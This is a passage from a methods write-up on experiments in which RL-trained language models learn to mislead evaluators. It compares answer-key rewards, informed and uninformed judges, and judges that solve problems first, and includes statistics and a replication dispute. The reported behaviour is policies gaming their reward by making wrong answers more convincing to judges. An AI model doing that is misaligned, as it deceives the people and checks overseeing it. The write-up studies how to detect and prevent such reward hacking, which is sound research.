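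The same settings can still affect the two runs differently. In RLHF, developers commonly maximise the average reward minus β times the policy's distance from its starting point. Doubling every reward then has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a reward model with a wider range of scores lets the policy drift further. To prevent this, the experimenter can rescale both reward models to have the same mean and spread on the starting policy's outputs. GRPO usually divides rewards by their spread within each group of samples, which cancels the scale. Measuring how far each policy has moved by the end is also useful, because a run may show no misleading behaviour simply because training hardly changed the policy. Wang (2026) took this measurement for most runs in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*.

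Some runs fail, and the experimenter should decide in advance what to do with them. Yue and Vance counted a run as failed if the model answered "I don't know" to at least 95% of the test questions. They excluded these runs, 31 of the 814, from comparisons between evaluators and had no other exclusion rule. Failures may be more common in one arm than the other. With one of their models on one dataset, four of six answer-key runs failed, so dropping them makes the answer key look safer to train with than it was. Reporting the comparison both with and without the failed runs avoids this problem.

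### Retraining a learned reward model

An LLM judge can use a story as soon as its prompt contains one, but a learned reward model may not if its training examples had no stories, because it learned to predict ratings from the argument alone. The experimenter has to retrain the reward model with the story in every example.

The ratings may also need replacing. If the raters had not read the stories, as with the task-specific reward model for QuALITY, adding the story to the reward model's input does not correct their ratings. An informed reward model needs ratings from people who had access to the story, or labels made from the correct answers.

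A swap test shows whether the retraining worked. The experimenter keeps the question, answer and argument fixed, replaces the story with one that makes a different answer correct, and checks whether the reward model's score changes. If it doesn't, the reward model isn't using the story, and the run meant to be informed is actually uninformed.

### Scoring every run the same way

Training rewards from the two runs are not comparable. A reward model's scale is arbitrary, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll note of their own training curves. Rewards on a common scale can also mislead. In Zhang's study, the arm with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward, but the two arms finished within 0.2 points of each other on unseen problems. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with several judges, and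 every policy ended near the maximum reward from its own judge. When a separate, stronger judge evaluated these policies, some scored highly and others showed severe reward hacking.

Every run therefore needs two measurements separate from its own training reward. A truth check, such as an answer key, measures accuracy. A frozen copy of the uninformed evaluator grades outputs from every run, including the informed one, and its false-positive rate shows how convincing the wrong answers are to an evaluator without the context. If the evaluator produces a score, the cut-off for acceptance should also stay fixed. Wang set it before training, at the level where each judge accepted 80% of the starting policies' right answers.

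The acceptance rate alone is not enough, because it combines accuracy with two kinds of verdict. In the notation of Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, slightly simplified,

acceptance rate = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR,

where TPR is the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts and FPR is the false-positive rate. Suppose accuracy is 50%, TPR 80% and FPR 40%, so that the evaluator accepts 60% of outputs. If accuracy rises to 80% and the other rates stay the same, it accepts 72%. It also accepts 72% if accuracy stays at 50% and the FPR climbs to 64%. The first policy got better at the task and the second got better at misleading, with identical acceptance rates.

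Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, instead measured the agreement between a frozen judge and the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, and counted a fall in it during training as reward hacking. The coefficient draws on all four combinations of right or wrong and accepted or rejected answers, so it also falls when the judge starts rejecting right answers. It therefore cannot replace the false-positive rate in a study of misleading behaviour.

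The comparison is complicated because a policy's errors change as it learns. An accurate policy may fail only on hard questions, where its mistakes are harder to see. Wen and colleagues dealt with this by using only questions that both versions of their policy got wrong, but a successful informed run leaves few of these. If the starting policy gets 125 of 250 questions wrong and the informed policy gets only 25 wrong, they share at most 25, and each one changes the false-positive rate by at least four points. It helps to sample several answers per question and to report the rate for all wrong answers alongside the rate for questions both policies got wrong.

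Using the evaluator from the uninformed run is also somewhat unfair, because one policy trained against it and may have learned its quirks, while the other never encountered it. A second uninformed evaluator, which neither run used, shows how much of the effect carries over. Zhou trained a policy on the verdicts of a Qwen model, and that judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%. On the same policy's outputs, the false-positive rate of a Llama judge not used in training rose much less, from 48% to 57%. If the claim is about misleading people, people have to do this final grading, without knowing which run produced each output.

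In the truth check, a policy's accuracy depends on whether the experimenter samples its answers at random or uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a 3-billion-parameter judge for 50 steps. Its sampled accuracy rose by 23 points, but its greedy accuracy rose by only 3.5, with an interval that included zero. Training had mostly made the policy give its most probable answer more often. An experimenter who looked only at sampled answers would have concluded that the policy was learning mathematics quickly.

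### The difference-in-differences calculation

Let F be the false-positive rate of the common uninformed evaluator. The effect of withholding the context is the rise in F during the uninformed run minus its rise during the informed run:

effect = (F_uninformed, after − F_uninformed, before) − (F_informed, after − F_informed, before)

In an invented example, F starts at 40% in both runs. It rises 25 points to 65% in the uninformed run and 7 points to 47% in the informed run. By this calculation, 25 − 7 = 18 points of the uninformed run's rise come from the withheld context and the remaining 7 from other effects of training.

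Both runs start from the same checkpoint and face the same evaluator, so their "before" values cancel and 65 − 47 gives the same 18 points. The starting value is still needed to find the other 7 points, and it also matters if the runs had to start from different checkpoints, for example because the informed policy needed separate fine-tuning.

Economists developed this subtraction for treatments they cannot assign themselves, such as a new law in one region. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that the change in the untreated group captures everything that would have changed in the treated group anyway (*A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data*, 2025). If it doesn't, the estimate mixes the treatment's effect with the difference in trends (*Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, 2023). Here withholding the context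 is the treatment, and the informed run is the untreated group. The experimenter controls both runs, so the assumption is much easier to defend than in economics. But it fails if the runs differ in any other setting. For example, if the informed evaluator is also stricter, some of the 18 points may be due to strictness.

The split has other weaknesses. If the informed evaluator cannot make good use of the context, some of the effect of missing information remains in the informed run, and 18 points underestimates that effect. The 7 points are harder to interpret. They measure what informed training did to the policy's wrong answers, and uninformed training may not have had the same effect. For instance, an informed evaluator might teach the policy to quote real passages, which would make even its wrong answers more convincing to someone without access to the story. Calling the 7 points "the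 effect of training in general" assumes that the effects of training and of missing information add up.

A rate that starts high has little room to rise. Wang corrected for this by dividing the rise by the room available, (F_after − F_before) / (1 − F_before). In the invented example, the rate rises by 42% of the available room in the uninformed run and 12% in the informed run. The correction makes it easier to compare experiments with different starting rates, though it doesn't change which run had the larger effect here.

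The same subtraction can compare groups of questions within an experiment. Withholding context should hurt results most on questions where the evaluator needs it, and little elsewhere. On the 47 unseen problems whose original tests were known to pass some wrong programs, Zhang found that the arm trained with the extra tests finished 1.60 points ahead. On the other 81 the arms were almost level, giving a difference-in-differences of 1.63 points. The result is fragile, because five problems supplied 60% of the gap and the gap ran the other way in a second family of models, so Zhang treats it as exploratory.

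### An interval across seeds

The unit of evidence is the training run. Grading ten thousand outputs from one pair of runs gives a precise figure for that pair, but does not measure how much the figure would change with another seed. That variation can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, found more variation between seeds than between any of the training recipes it compared.

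With paired seeds, the experimenter calculates the effect for each seed and then averages. Suppose five seeds give effects of 14, 23, 17, 21 and 15 points. The mean is 18 and the standard deviation s is 3.9. The 95% interval is the mean ± t × s/√n, where n is the number of seeds and t is 2.78 for five seeds. This gives 18 ± 4.8, or about 13 to 23 points. With the same spread, three seeds would give ± 9.6 and two would give ± 35. The same formula applied to the informed run's own rises gives an interval for the 7 points. If the seeds are not paired, the experimenter uses a Welch interval instead, which allows the two arms to have different spreads.

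Five seeds are still few. Zhang notes that a test based only on the signs of five differences cannot give a p-value below 0.031, because all five would come out positive one time in 32 even if the context had no effect. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning outside language models, the 95% interval shrank from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five.

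Detecting a small effect takes many more runs than detecting one of 18 points. The standard calculation gives about 15.7 × (s/d)² runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d between two unpaired arms at the 5% significance level. Here s is now the standard deviation across seeds within an arm. If s is 5 points, each arm needs 16 runs to detect a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and nearly 100 for 2. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives a similar estimate of about 11 seeds per arm for a 6.3-point effect.

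Retraining the reward model adds another source of random variation. If all five informed runs use the same reward model, they share the chance effects of its training, so the interval across policy seeds doesn't include this variation. Training a separate reward model for each seed would include it, but takes more compute.

To claim that misleading behaviour has vanished, the experimenter should name the smallest rise that would matter and check that the whole interval for the measured rise lies below it. An interval that includes zero is not enough, because a noisy experiment can easily produce one. Zhang set the margin at 1.5 points before training. The measured gap between the arms was 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75, so Zhang could rule out an average loss of 1.5 points or more at that scale.

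### Reading the pattern of results

Interpreting the result requires both the false-positive rate and accuracy. If misleading behaviour disappears while accuracy stays flat, the policy may have lacked the context to answer correctly. The informed evaluator may also have rejected nearly every output, which would leave GRPO with almost no training signal because outputs with equal scores provide none.

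If misleading behaviour persists, the evaluator may have had the context but used it poorly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes how policies can learn to exploit even judges that compare each answer with a reference. An answer-key run helps here because it removes the judge's errors as well as its lack of information.

If a policy's accuracy stays flat under an uninformed evaluator, that is evidence against the evaluator only when the policy can learn from a better one. Wang's smallest policy made no detectable gain in greedy accuracy even when it was rewarded using the answer key, so its lack of progress under the judges is not evidence against them.

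The first three rows of the table assume that the uninformed run did produce misleading behaviour.

| Result of the informed run | Reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading behaviour vanishes and accuracy rises | The withheld context caused the effect in this setup, and the policy was able to learn the task | Whether strictness or another setting changed along with the context |
| Misleading behaviour vanishes and accuracy stays flat | Persuasion stopped paying, but the policy did not learn to answer correctly | Whether the policy had the context it needed, how much the evaluator accepted, and how far the policy moved |
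| Misleading behaviour persists | Missing context is not the whole explanation | Whether the evaluator used the context, and whether the effect survives an answer-key reward |
| Neither run learns: accuracy and the false-positive rate stay flat in both | There is no effect to explain, so the comparison says nothing about its cause | Whether a larger policy, longer training or easier questions produce any learning |

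## Rewarding the model with the correct answer

Wen and colleagues, Zhou, and Wang each compared policies rewarded using an answer key with policies rewarded using an evaluator's scores. In the first two studies, evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers from the policy trained on the answer key. Wang used the answer key to check whether the policies could learn the task at all, and one of the two policies showed no clear gain.

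### Stories and programs

Wen and colleagues ran their control to test whether flaws in the training reward had caused their main result. They repeated the training with a reward that had no such flaws, given to a QuALITY answer only if it was correct and to an APPS program only if it passed all of its tests. People then judged the new policies' outputs on 160 of the 250 questions from the main study.

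Correctness rose, whereas it had barely changed under the original rewards. Acceptance rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate increased much less than in the main experiment, where it had risen by 18 to 24 points. Wen and colleagues concluded that imperfections in the original rewards had led the policy to exploit human weaknesses.

For the story questions, part of that drop came from evaluators being unsure. The answer-key reward did not depend on how well the policy argued, and its explanations were generally unconvincing. Many evaluators therefore chose "not sure", which counted as a rejection. Suppose that people judge 100 wrong answers from a policy trained to persuade and accept 65, reject 20 and are unsure about 15. With weaker explanations, they might accept 45, reject 20 and be unsure about 35. The false-positive rate falls by 20 points, but people recognise no more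 of the wrong answers. Weak explanations also made evaluators less likely to accept the policy's right answers, which helps explain how acceptance could stall while correctness rose.

The programming comparison better isolates the effect of a more informed reward, because both rewards grade the whole output, the program. The second reward uses the full set of tests, which includes the two easy ones used by the first, so it has all the first reward's information and more. With the second reward, evaluators became more confident about the programs, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness better. However, the second reward is also stricter, because a program passes all its tests less often than it passes the two easy ones.

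The sample size limits the precision of both comparisons. The starting policy was wrong on roughly half of the questions, so the false-positive rate is calculated from at most about 80 answers per task. With that many answers, a rate near 50% has a standard error of more than five points. This is precise enough to distinguish a small rise from a 24-point rise, but not from no rise at all.

The rise in correctness on QuALITY is also relevant to the dispute over the missing text. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports an audit that found the shortened stories mostly insufficient. If the answer-key run used the same stories, the policy became more accurate despite the missing text, so it had some room to improve, and the learned reward models did not produce that improvement.

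### Self-play on word problems

Zhou used GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, where a program can check the final number. Qwen3-4B was both the policy and the judge. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them without a reference answer. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou ran two rounds with each of three seeds. He deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning mode and requiring a fixed answer format.

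On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. Since the model being trained was also the judge, it might have become a more lenient grader. To rule this out, Zhou had the untrained model grade the answers from before and after training on a sample of 128 questions. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. They were neatly laid out but had faulty arithmetic.

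The control used an exact match against the correct answer as the reward instead of the judge's verdict, and kept the algorithm and data the same. In this comparison, the judge-trained policy gained 14 points of acceptance while its accuracy stayed flat. This gain is the right one to compare with the control, rather than the 22 points in the main experiment. The policy trained on exact matches gained 3 points of accuracy, and its gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 1 point.

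The false-positive rate can change slightly even if the gap between acceptance and accuracy stays constant. At the start, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. If it still accepted 96% of right answers later, a 14-point rise in acceptance at constant accuracy means that the false-positive rate rose by about 18 points. In the answer-key run, accuracy and acceptance both rose by about 3 points. For acceptance to rise as much as accuracy, the judge must have accepted about 68% of the remaining wrong answers. By this estimate, the answer key removed about 15 of the 18 points. The other 3 may reflect only a change in which answers were wrong, if the ones that became right had been easy to reject.

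Zhou also ran the self-play loop with Gemma-3-12B, using the same settings for five seeds and 256 test questions for each. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, acceptance fell by about 5 points and 1 point, and the false-positive rate did not rise. The policies that learned to mislead also wrote longer answers, and the length limit cut off 40% to 44% of their answers, compared with 14% at the start.

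This variation makes a single informed run weak evidence. If three in five uninformed runs produce misleading behaviour, a run with the answer key would show none 40% of the time even if the key made no difference. Three such runs would all show none 6% of the time, and four would 3% of the time. The rate of three in five is itself a rough estimate, because a result from five runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. At 15%, five informed runs would all show no misleading behaviour by chance 44% of the time.

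### Whether the policy could have learned the task

Wang used GRPO to train two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K. A separate judge, which did not change during training, received each problem and solution and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Wang combined the policies with eight judges into 12 pairs. The policy's average greedy accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points in any pair at any stage of training, while acceptance by the judge rose in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it.

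To test whether the judges had prevented the policies from learning, Wang repeated the training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wang trained each policy for 150 steps with two seeds and measured greedy accuracy on 500 unseen problems. Before these runs, Wang had defined "detected learning" as a gain in both seeds and a 95% interval entirely above zero.

The larger policy passed, with its accuracy rising by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6). The gains in its two seeds were 5.8 and 5.0 points. The same recipe could improve this policy, so its flat accuracy under the judges was due to the reward. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (interval −1.5 to 5.9), but one seed lost 0.8 points while the other gained 5.2.

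Even the best reward available for this task produced no detectable gain in the smaller policy's accuracy, so Wang could not attribute that policy's flat accuracy to the judge. The policy may have been too small, or 150 training steps may have been too few. In either case, its accuracy would have stayed flat whatever the judge knew.

The smaller policy may still have been able to learn. Its interval includes gains as large as the larger policy's, and longer training might have helped. Both intervals come from resampling test problems, so they leave out most of the variation between training runs. If they are calculated across the two seeds instead, the larger policy's interval runs from about 0 to 10 points and the smaller policy's from −36 to 40.

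Training with some judges lowered the small policy's accuracy, and the control lets Wang's readers attribute the drop to the judges. The table gives average accuracy with greedy decoding on 200 unseen problems, before training and after 150 steps.

| Source of the reward | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 33% → 32% | 61% → 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 33% → 33% | 61% → 61% |
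| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 33% → 25% | 61% → 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B judge | 33% → 11% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 33% → 9% | 61% → 43% |

Training with the answer key left the small policy's accuracy almost unchanged, while training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge cut it by nearly three quarters. The control therefore supports attributing the loss to the judge rather than to the recipe alone, but not attributing the missing gain to the judge, because the policy hardly improved with the answer key either.

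Wang published accuracy for the answer-key runs but no acceptance or false-positive rates, so these runs can show whether a policy could learn, but not whether its wrong answers became more convincing.

### A judge that writes its own answer first

Unlike the QuALITY reward models, Zhou's and Wang's judges had all the context they needed, because a word problem contains the information required to solve it. In one of Wang's examples, three children draw pictures and the question asks for the total. The policy correctly found that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gave the sum as 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted the answer. An answer key would have exposed the mistake, but the judge could also have found it by adding the numbers.

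Zhou tested whether the judge could do better without new information. One version had instructions to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Another had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and could accept only if the two matched. It accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. Both versions used the same model and could see the policy's answer. A third version solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer.

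| What the judge did | Could see the policy's answer | False-positive rate after self-play | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored the answer | Yes | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Scored it, with instructions to solve the problem first | Yes | 71.9% | 128 |
| Wrote its own answer, then compared | Yes | 1.2% | 128 |
| Solved the problem blind, then compared | No | 1.0% | 1,319 |

None of these judges had the answer key. The blind version also accepted 97% of right answers, so it did not get its low false-positive rate by rejecting everything. The effect isn't limited to Qwen, since a Llama judge that wrote its own answer first accepted only 3.5% of wrong answers.

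Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, meaning that the judge's verdict depends on the answer it has just seen. The judge may also have had too little room to reason. Its ordinary output format puts the score before the explanation, so it had to give a score before writing out any calculation. In the Gemma experiment, the blind solver had its reasoning mode on and could write 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256. Testing a judge that does its working first but doesn't have to commit to an answer would help separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, the judge improved without learning anything new about the problem, so the distinction matters little for the question of missing information.

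Zhou then used the blind solver's verdict as the training reward. Across three seeds and both rounds of self-play, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and accuracy stayed roughly flat. With the Gemma policy, where Qwen3-4B was the solver, the acceptance rate stayed almost equal to accuracy in all three seeds, although two of those seeds had produced misleading behaviour under the ordinary judge.

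These runs show that the policy did not learn to fool the blind solver. The published false-positive rates for these runs are the blind solver's own, so they don't directly show whether the policy's wrong answers stayed unconvincing to an ordinary judge. Indirect evidence suggests they did. The blind solver was right about 93% of the time, so its verdicts were close to those of an answer key, and training the policy on the answer key had hardly changed how often the ordinary judge accepted its answers.

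An answer-key control can therefore show that the judge's reward caused misleading behaviour, but not that the judge lacked information. In Zhou's experiment, the answer key removed the effect, but it seems that giving the same judge a better procedure would have removed it too. A researcher who ran only the answer-key control might have reported that the judge needed the reference answer, when it already had enough information to work out the answer.

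A run in which the judge must write its own answer before judging would help to separate these explanations. If this judge prevents misleading behaviour as well as the answer key does, the original judge had enough information but used it badly. If only the answer key works, the judge lacked either the information or the skill to solve the task. The experimenter can then supply the missing context to see which it lacked.

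Wang's main comparison also shows the effect of a judge's skill when information is constant, since all eight judges received the same kind of prompt without a reference answer. After 100 to 150 steps, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 47% and 54% of the two policies' wrong answers, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training were usually fooled less in the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 pairs. Size alone did not explain the differences between judges. For the 0.5B policy, the false-positive rate rose 37% of the way from its starting value to 100% under the 7B Qwen judge, 67% under an 8B Llama judge and 85% under a 7B OLMo judge.

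The judge's lead over the policy poorly predicted how quickly the policy learned to fool it. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy. Yet the smaller judge's false-positive rate had risen half as far as it could after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger judge. With only two policies and 12 pairs, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the lead from the effect of the judge's own skill.

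Adding more judges of the same kind did not solve the problem. Zhou trained a policy on the joint verdict of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which counted an answer as correct only if all three accepted it. The share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. The false-positive rate of a larger Qwen judge that took no part in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Zhou explains this with a simple model in which each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. Plausibility is a single scale that all the judges share. The same is then true of any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept can never turn acceptance into rejection, so making wrong answers more plausible raises the false-positive rate for both majority and unanimous votes. This conclusion depends on the shared scale. A judge that checks answers by calculation doesn't follow that scale,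 and can reject errors that look plausible to the others.

### How large the gap can become

Zhou measures a judge's over-reporting by the gap between acceptance and accuracy. Subtracting accuracy from the earlier formula for the acceptance rate gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (1 − TPR).

FPR cannot exceed 1, and the second term can only reduce the gap, so the gap is at most 1 − accuracy. A policy that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 percentage points, and one that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of up to 10. This bound follows from the definitions, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments show how close training comes to the bound and how well the policy's starting accuracy predicts it.

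| Setting | Accuracy at the start | Largest possible gap | Gap after self-play | False-positive rate after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B policy, reasoning off | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
| 8B policy, reasoning off | 32% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
| 4B policy, reasoning on | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
| 4B policy, TruthfulQA | 89% | 11 points | −4 points | Not reported |

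On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct. With reasoning off, the 4B and 8B policies came within about 6 points of the bound. Studying misleading behaviour therefore requires a task on which the policy still makes many mistakes. If the policy starts at 89%, the gap can't exceed 11 points whatever the evaluator knows, which leaves little to explain with an informed run.

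The gap can also be small when the judge misses most errors. The 4B policy with reasoning on had a gap of only 9 points because it made few mistakes, but the judge accepted more than half of them. The false-positive rate is therefore more useful than the gap to someone relying on the judge to catch errors.

The gap is also a poor measure for comparing informed and uninformed runs, because it shrinks automatically as accuracy rises. If an informed run raises accuracy from 21% to 80%, its gap cannot exceed 20 points, even if an uninformed judge accepts every wrong answer. By this measure, the run would look far less misleading than Zhou's self-play run, although its errors would be harder to catch. The distortion is small in Zhou's own control, where accuracy rose by only 3 points.

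### When the judge cannot solve the task

A judge benefits from writing its own answer first only if that answer is usually right. Zhou gives a second bound for a judge that arrives at its answer independently of the policy's and accepts only an exact match. Such a judge can accept a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer itself, so its false-positive rate is at most its own error rate on the problems the policy gets wrong. With a solving accuracy of 93%, the bound is 7%. The observed rate was lower, at 1.2%, because two wrong calculations seldom end in the same number.

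The same bound provides a test for anchoring. The judge told to solve the problem first had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, ten times the limit for an independent solver of its ability, so either its verdicts depended on the answers it was shown or it did not follow the instructions. The relevant error rate is the judge's rate on problems the policy gets wrong, which may be higher than its overall rate because those problems tend to be harder and a judge from the same family may find the same ones hard.

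A programming test shows how selection can fail when the judge is too weak. Zhou did no training, but had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems, then kept the one the judge rated highest for each problem. Like training, this selection favors programs that score well with the judge. When the 1.7B model judged its own programs, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 percentage points for a single program to 59 for the best of 16, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

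When the judge had to sketch its own solution first, the effect depended on the judge's size. The 8B judge's gap for the best of 16 fell from 38 to 23 points. The 1.7B judge's gap rose from 59 to 64 points, because it was comparing the programs with its own solutions, most of which were wrong. A 14B judge did no better than the 8B one. The pattern was the same when the judge had to write a complete program instead of a sketch.

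Even the capable judges kept a gap of more than 20 points, compared with near-perfect results on word problems. Two correct programs can look different, so the judge has to decide whether they do the same thing rather than check for a match. Zhou leaves open how a judge could commit itself in advance on open-ended tasks, but suggests that it might write a marking scheme or executable tests.

Answers to questions about a story can be checked by exact match with the correct answer. A judge without the story cannot solve these questions, even if it is told to think independently. When there are two options, a judge that picks the wrong one makes the same mistake as a policy that is wrong, so its false-positive rate equals its error rate on the questions the policy gets wrong. If LLM judges did as well on those questions as they did overall in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a judge that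 answers first would accept about 52% of wrong answers without the story and about 7.5% with it.

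## Repeating the story experiment with the story restored

After auditing the code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll trained a policy on the story questions again, this time giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it near 50%. They attribute the original result to the missing text, and their runs do show that the text matters a great deal for accuracy. But the reward hacking they were looking for had already disappeared in a run without the full story, so restoring the story can't have removed it.

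The project grew out of Fluri's 2024 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which also supplied the computing power. The team sent first results to the original study's lead author in late 2024 and more in June 2025. They published in December 2025.

### The three runs

Curve A is from the original study, and run B is the reproduction. Run B used roughly the original setup, and as in the original, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

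Run C made three changes:

- The policy and the reward model both received the full story.
- Llama-3.1-8B replaced Llama-2-7B as the policy, because it can process 128,000 tokens instead of 4,096.
- Both prompts were new. The original policy gave its answer first and then argued for it, while the new prompt asked for the reasoning first and the answer last. The reward model's prompt now resembled the judge's instructions in the debate experiment by Khan and colleagues.

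Run D kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story again, so the policy received only a short opening and the reward model received none of it.

| Run | Policy | Prompts | Story for the policy | Story for the reward model | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Llama-2-7B | Original | Opening only | None | Falls slightly |
| C | Llama-3.1-8B | New | Full | Full | 49% → 72% |
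| D | Llama-3.1-8B | New | Opening only | None | Stays close to chance |

The numbering of these changes is confusing. The critics list the full story first but elsewhere call it change 2, and their caption describes run D as "Changes 1 + 3". A reader on the forum where they first posted the work asked whether they meant 2 + 3. Their description of the run makes clear that D has the new model and prompts but not the full story.

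Run C also differed from B in its training settings. The new model needed manual tuning of the learning rate, its schedule and the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, along with changes to save memory.

Each run with full stories took about three days on eight Nvidia A100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours, and barely fitted in their memory. The team could do only one run at a time and usually waited days for the machines. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll say they left out further runs partly for these reasons. They do not report the number of seeds or an interval for C or D, so it is safest to treat each as a single run.

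They used only the general reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena preferences, and had no people judge the outputs. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, since it was not given the stories either, but they did not retrain with it. They also did not retrain on the programming task and only checked the published starting checkpoint, which solved 35% of the problems, about as many as in the original study.

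### Two sets of figures for run C

In the main text, run C's accuracy is 49% before training and 72% after it. The appendix describes a training curve that rises from 36% to 70% over 30,000 episodes. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll don't explain the difference.

The 36% figure is oddly low, because a policy that guesses between two options should score about 50%. The likely reason is that the policy now had to reason before answering, and sometimes reached the length limit before giving an answer. The critics mention a temporary increase in such unfinished outputs during the first 75 of 536 training steps, together with a dip in the curve.

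Suppose an output with no answer counts as wrong and the policy guessed with 50% accuracy whenever it finished. An accuracy of 36% then means that 72% of outputs finished, since 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36. Finishing every output would raise accuracy to 50% without any better reading of the story. That would account for 14 points of the 34-point rise, and the remaining 20 are close to the 23 points in the main text. This is only a reconstruction, and the two sets of figures may come from different questions. Still, 23 points is a better estimate than 34 of what the policy learned about answering.

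The policy started at 49%, so having the full story did not help it before reinforcement learning. The critics attribute this mostly to limited work on the fine-tuning stage. After training, its answers were split fairly evenly between A and B, so it was no longer defaulting to one letter. It still got 28% of the questions wrong, while GPT-4o had missed only 5% to 8% with the full text.

### What the story did for accuracy

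Runs C and D share a model and prompts, which makes them the best-controlled pair in the replication. Accuracy ended at 72% in one and near 50% in the other. Although each is a single run, a difference this large is unlikely to come from the random seed alone.

This doesn't show that the reward model needed the story, because the policy in run D could rarely find the answer in the opening it received. By the earlier estimate, a policy reading such a short extract could reach about 56% at most, plus a few points from clues in the options. Even an evaluator with the complete answer key could not have raised run D close to 72%.

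The policy's access to the story could explain the whole gain. Right answers may be easier to argue for, so a reward model that didn't use the story could still have scored accurate answers higher. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report no test of whether changing the story changed the reward model's scores, so their result doesn't show that the reward model used the story.

### Reward hacking disappeared before the story came back

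The critics define reward hacking here as a rise in the training reward together with a fall in accuracy. By that definition, it occurred in run B but not in run D. In both runs, the policy received too little of the story and the reward model received none of it, so the reward hacking must have disappeared because of the new model, the new prompts or the retuned settings.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of changing the model from that of changing the prompts, but argue that the original result looks fragile in either case. If changing the model removed the result, it may not generalise across models. If changing the prompts removed it, a modest gain in realism is enough to make it disappear. This is a fair criticism of the original study, but it is separate from the one about missing text.

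Their summary goes further and attributes the reward hacking in the training runs "entirely" to the two gaps in what the policy and the reward model could read. Run D contradicts this, because it had both gaps but did not produce the pattern. Together the runs show that missing text was not enough to produce the pattern with the new model and prompts. They don't show whether it was necessary in the original setup, because nobody ran that setup with the story restored.

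The critics also think it very unlikely that Llama 2 would have kept hacking the reward to the same extent if it could have read the full text, because Run C shows that a policy with the story can gain a lot by answering truthfully. This is plausible and fits the theory of what an informed evaluator rewards, but it is a prediction about a run that the critics did not do.

### How much depends on the definition

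Run D was also a weak test, because accuracy had almost no room to fall. In the original study it fell from about 52% to about 50%, as happens when a policy loses its slight knowledge of the answers and settles on one letter. Run C started at 49%. If run D started near there too, its policy had no such knowledge to lose, and accuracy could have fallen further only if the policy preferred wrong answers or failed to answer. If the policy left some outputs unfinished early in training, learning to finish them would also have pushed accuracy up, which could hide a small decline.

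The results read differently under the wider definition of reward hacking, in which the training reward rises and the true reward does not. This definition is closer to what Wen and colleagues looked for. The critics say their reward curves show only that the reward rose during training. If that includes run D, its policy earned more reward while staying near chance, so it was still reward hacking in the wider sense. Only run C, which had the full story, gained both reward and right answers.

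The wider definition therefore helps the critics' case, because it makes C against D a real comparison between a run with reward hacking and a run without it, with the story as the difference between them. "Entirely" would still be too strong, because the comparison closes both gaps at once and may rest on one seed per run.

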